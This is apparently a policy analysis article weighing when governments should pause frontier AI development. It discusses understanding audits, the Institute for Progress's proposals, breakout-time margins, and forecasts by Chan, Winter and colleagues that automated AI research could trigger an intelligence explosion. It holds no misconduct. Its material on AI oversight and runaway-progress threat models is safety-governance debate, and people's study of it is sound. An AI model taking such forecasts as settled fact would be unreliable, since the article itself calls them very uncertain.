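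These audits wouldn't saturate as models improved, since better AI would probably make them harder to pass. A false alarm would also do fairly little harm, because it would stop one project and not the whole company. But the audits detect a loss of human understanding, which isn't the same as fast progress. A team could explain all its work while AI made it five times as productive, or fail an audit because it had carelessly accepted code from a mediocre model.

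Every independent body needs expertise and access. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside frontier companies. It also wants the center to draw up guidelines in advance, including risk thresholds and what should happen when a company exceeds them. Without this preparation, an independent body might have the authority to call a pause but depend on the companies for nearly all its evidence.

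### Pause now, draw the line low, or wait?

People who agree that the signals are unreliable draw opposite conclusions. Dickens wants to pause as soon as possible, partly because he expects a later pause to be harder. As AI approaches human level, it becomes more valuable, and the industry will lobby harder to continue. If one person with the latest model can do research that used to take a team of specialists, secret projects will be much harder to detect. AI may also have changed society so much by then that today's plans no longer work. The AI Futures Project adds that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a milestone, it may already have reached more dangerous ones.

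Dickens concedes that if AI starts to take people's jobs, the public may turn against it strongly enough to make a later pause easier. The AI Futures Project also thinks a slowdown is worth more once AI is doing much of the research, when the danger is greater. Its members disagree about whether to slow down sharply today, but they all support trying milder limits now. A pause that begins because nobody can measure the danger will also be hard to end, since governments would need some measure of safety to decide when development could resume.

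Another response is to accept that nobody can locate the danger precisely and to set the limit well below it, as the breakout-time proposal does with its margin of two to three years. If someone published a much more efficient way to train models, the breakout time would shrink, and governments would have to lower the permitted level of AI or restrict chips more tightly.

The main difficulty is that AI has probably passed this line already. Governments would have to withdraw models that hundreds of millions of people use, and they couldn't recall the capable models that anyone can already download. Breakout time is also a forecast, so it depends on the same disputed trends as the other triggers. Supporters can reply that restricting chips would lengthen breakout time without withdrawing as many models, and that a wide margin is valuable because forecasts are poor.

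The Institute for Progress concludes that the evidence doesn't yet justify slowing down. In August 2026, it accepted that companies were automating more of their research but found only limited evidence that this was speeding up AI progress in general. Given the benefits it expects from advanced AI, it recommends measures that would be useful even if the danger never materialised, such as better reporting, stronger defences against cyberattacks and technology for verifying agreements. Some sceptics think a pause wouldn't work anyway. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American there was no chance of a slowdown, even leaving China aside. His objection concerns whether companies would obey a trigger, so a better test would not answer it.

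The best argument against waiting is that companies use their most capable models internally first, so public evidence would be weak whether or not the danger was near. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI's use in research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. They want companies to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

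They also calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if historical estimates of the returns to AI research still held after full automation and nothing else got in the way. They stress that these estimates are very uncertain and that a shortage of computing power could prevent the acceleration. But if it did happen, a government that began to prepare only when the evidence became clear would probably be too late. Since August, METR's assessment of Anthropic has also strengthened the evidence that progress has sped up. The Institute for Progress would still have good reason to ask for more evidence before a full pause, but the case for waiting is weaker than when the institute made it.
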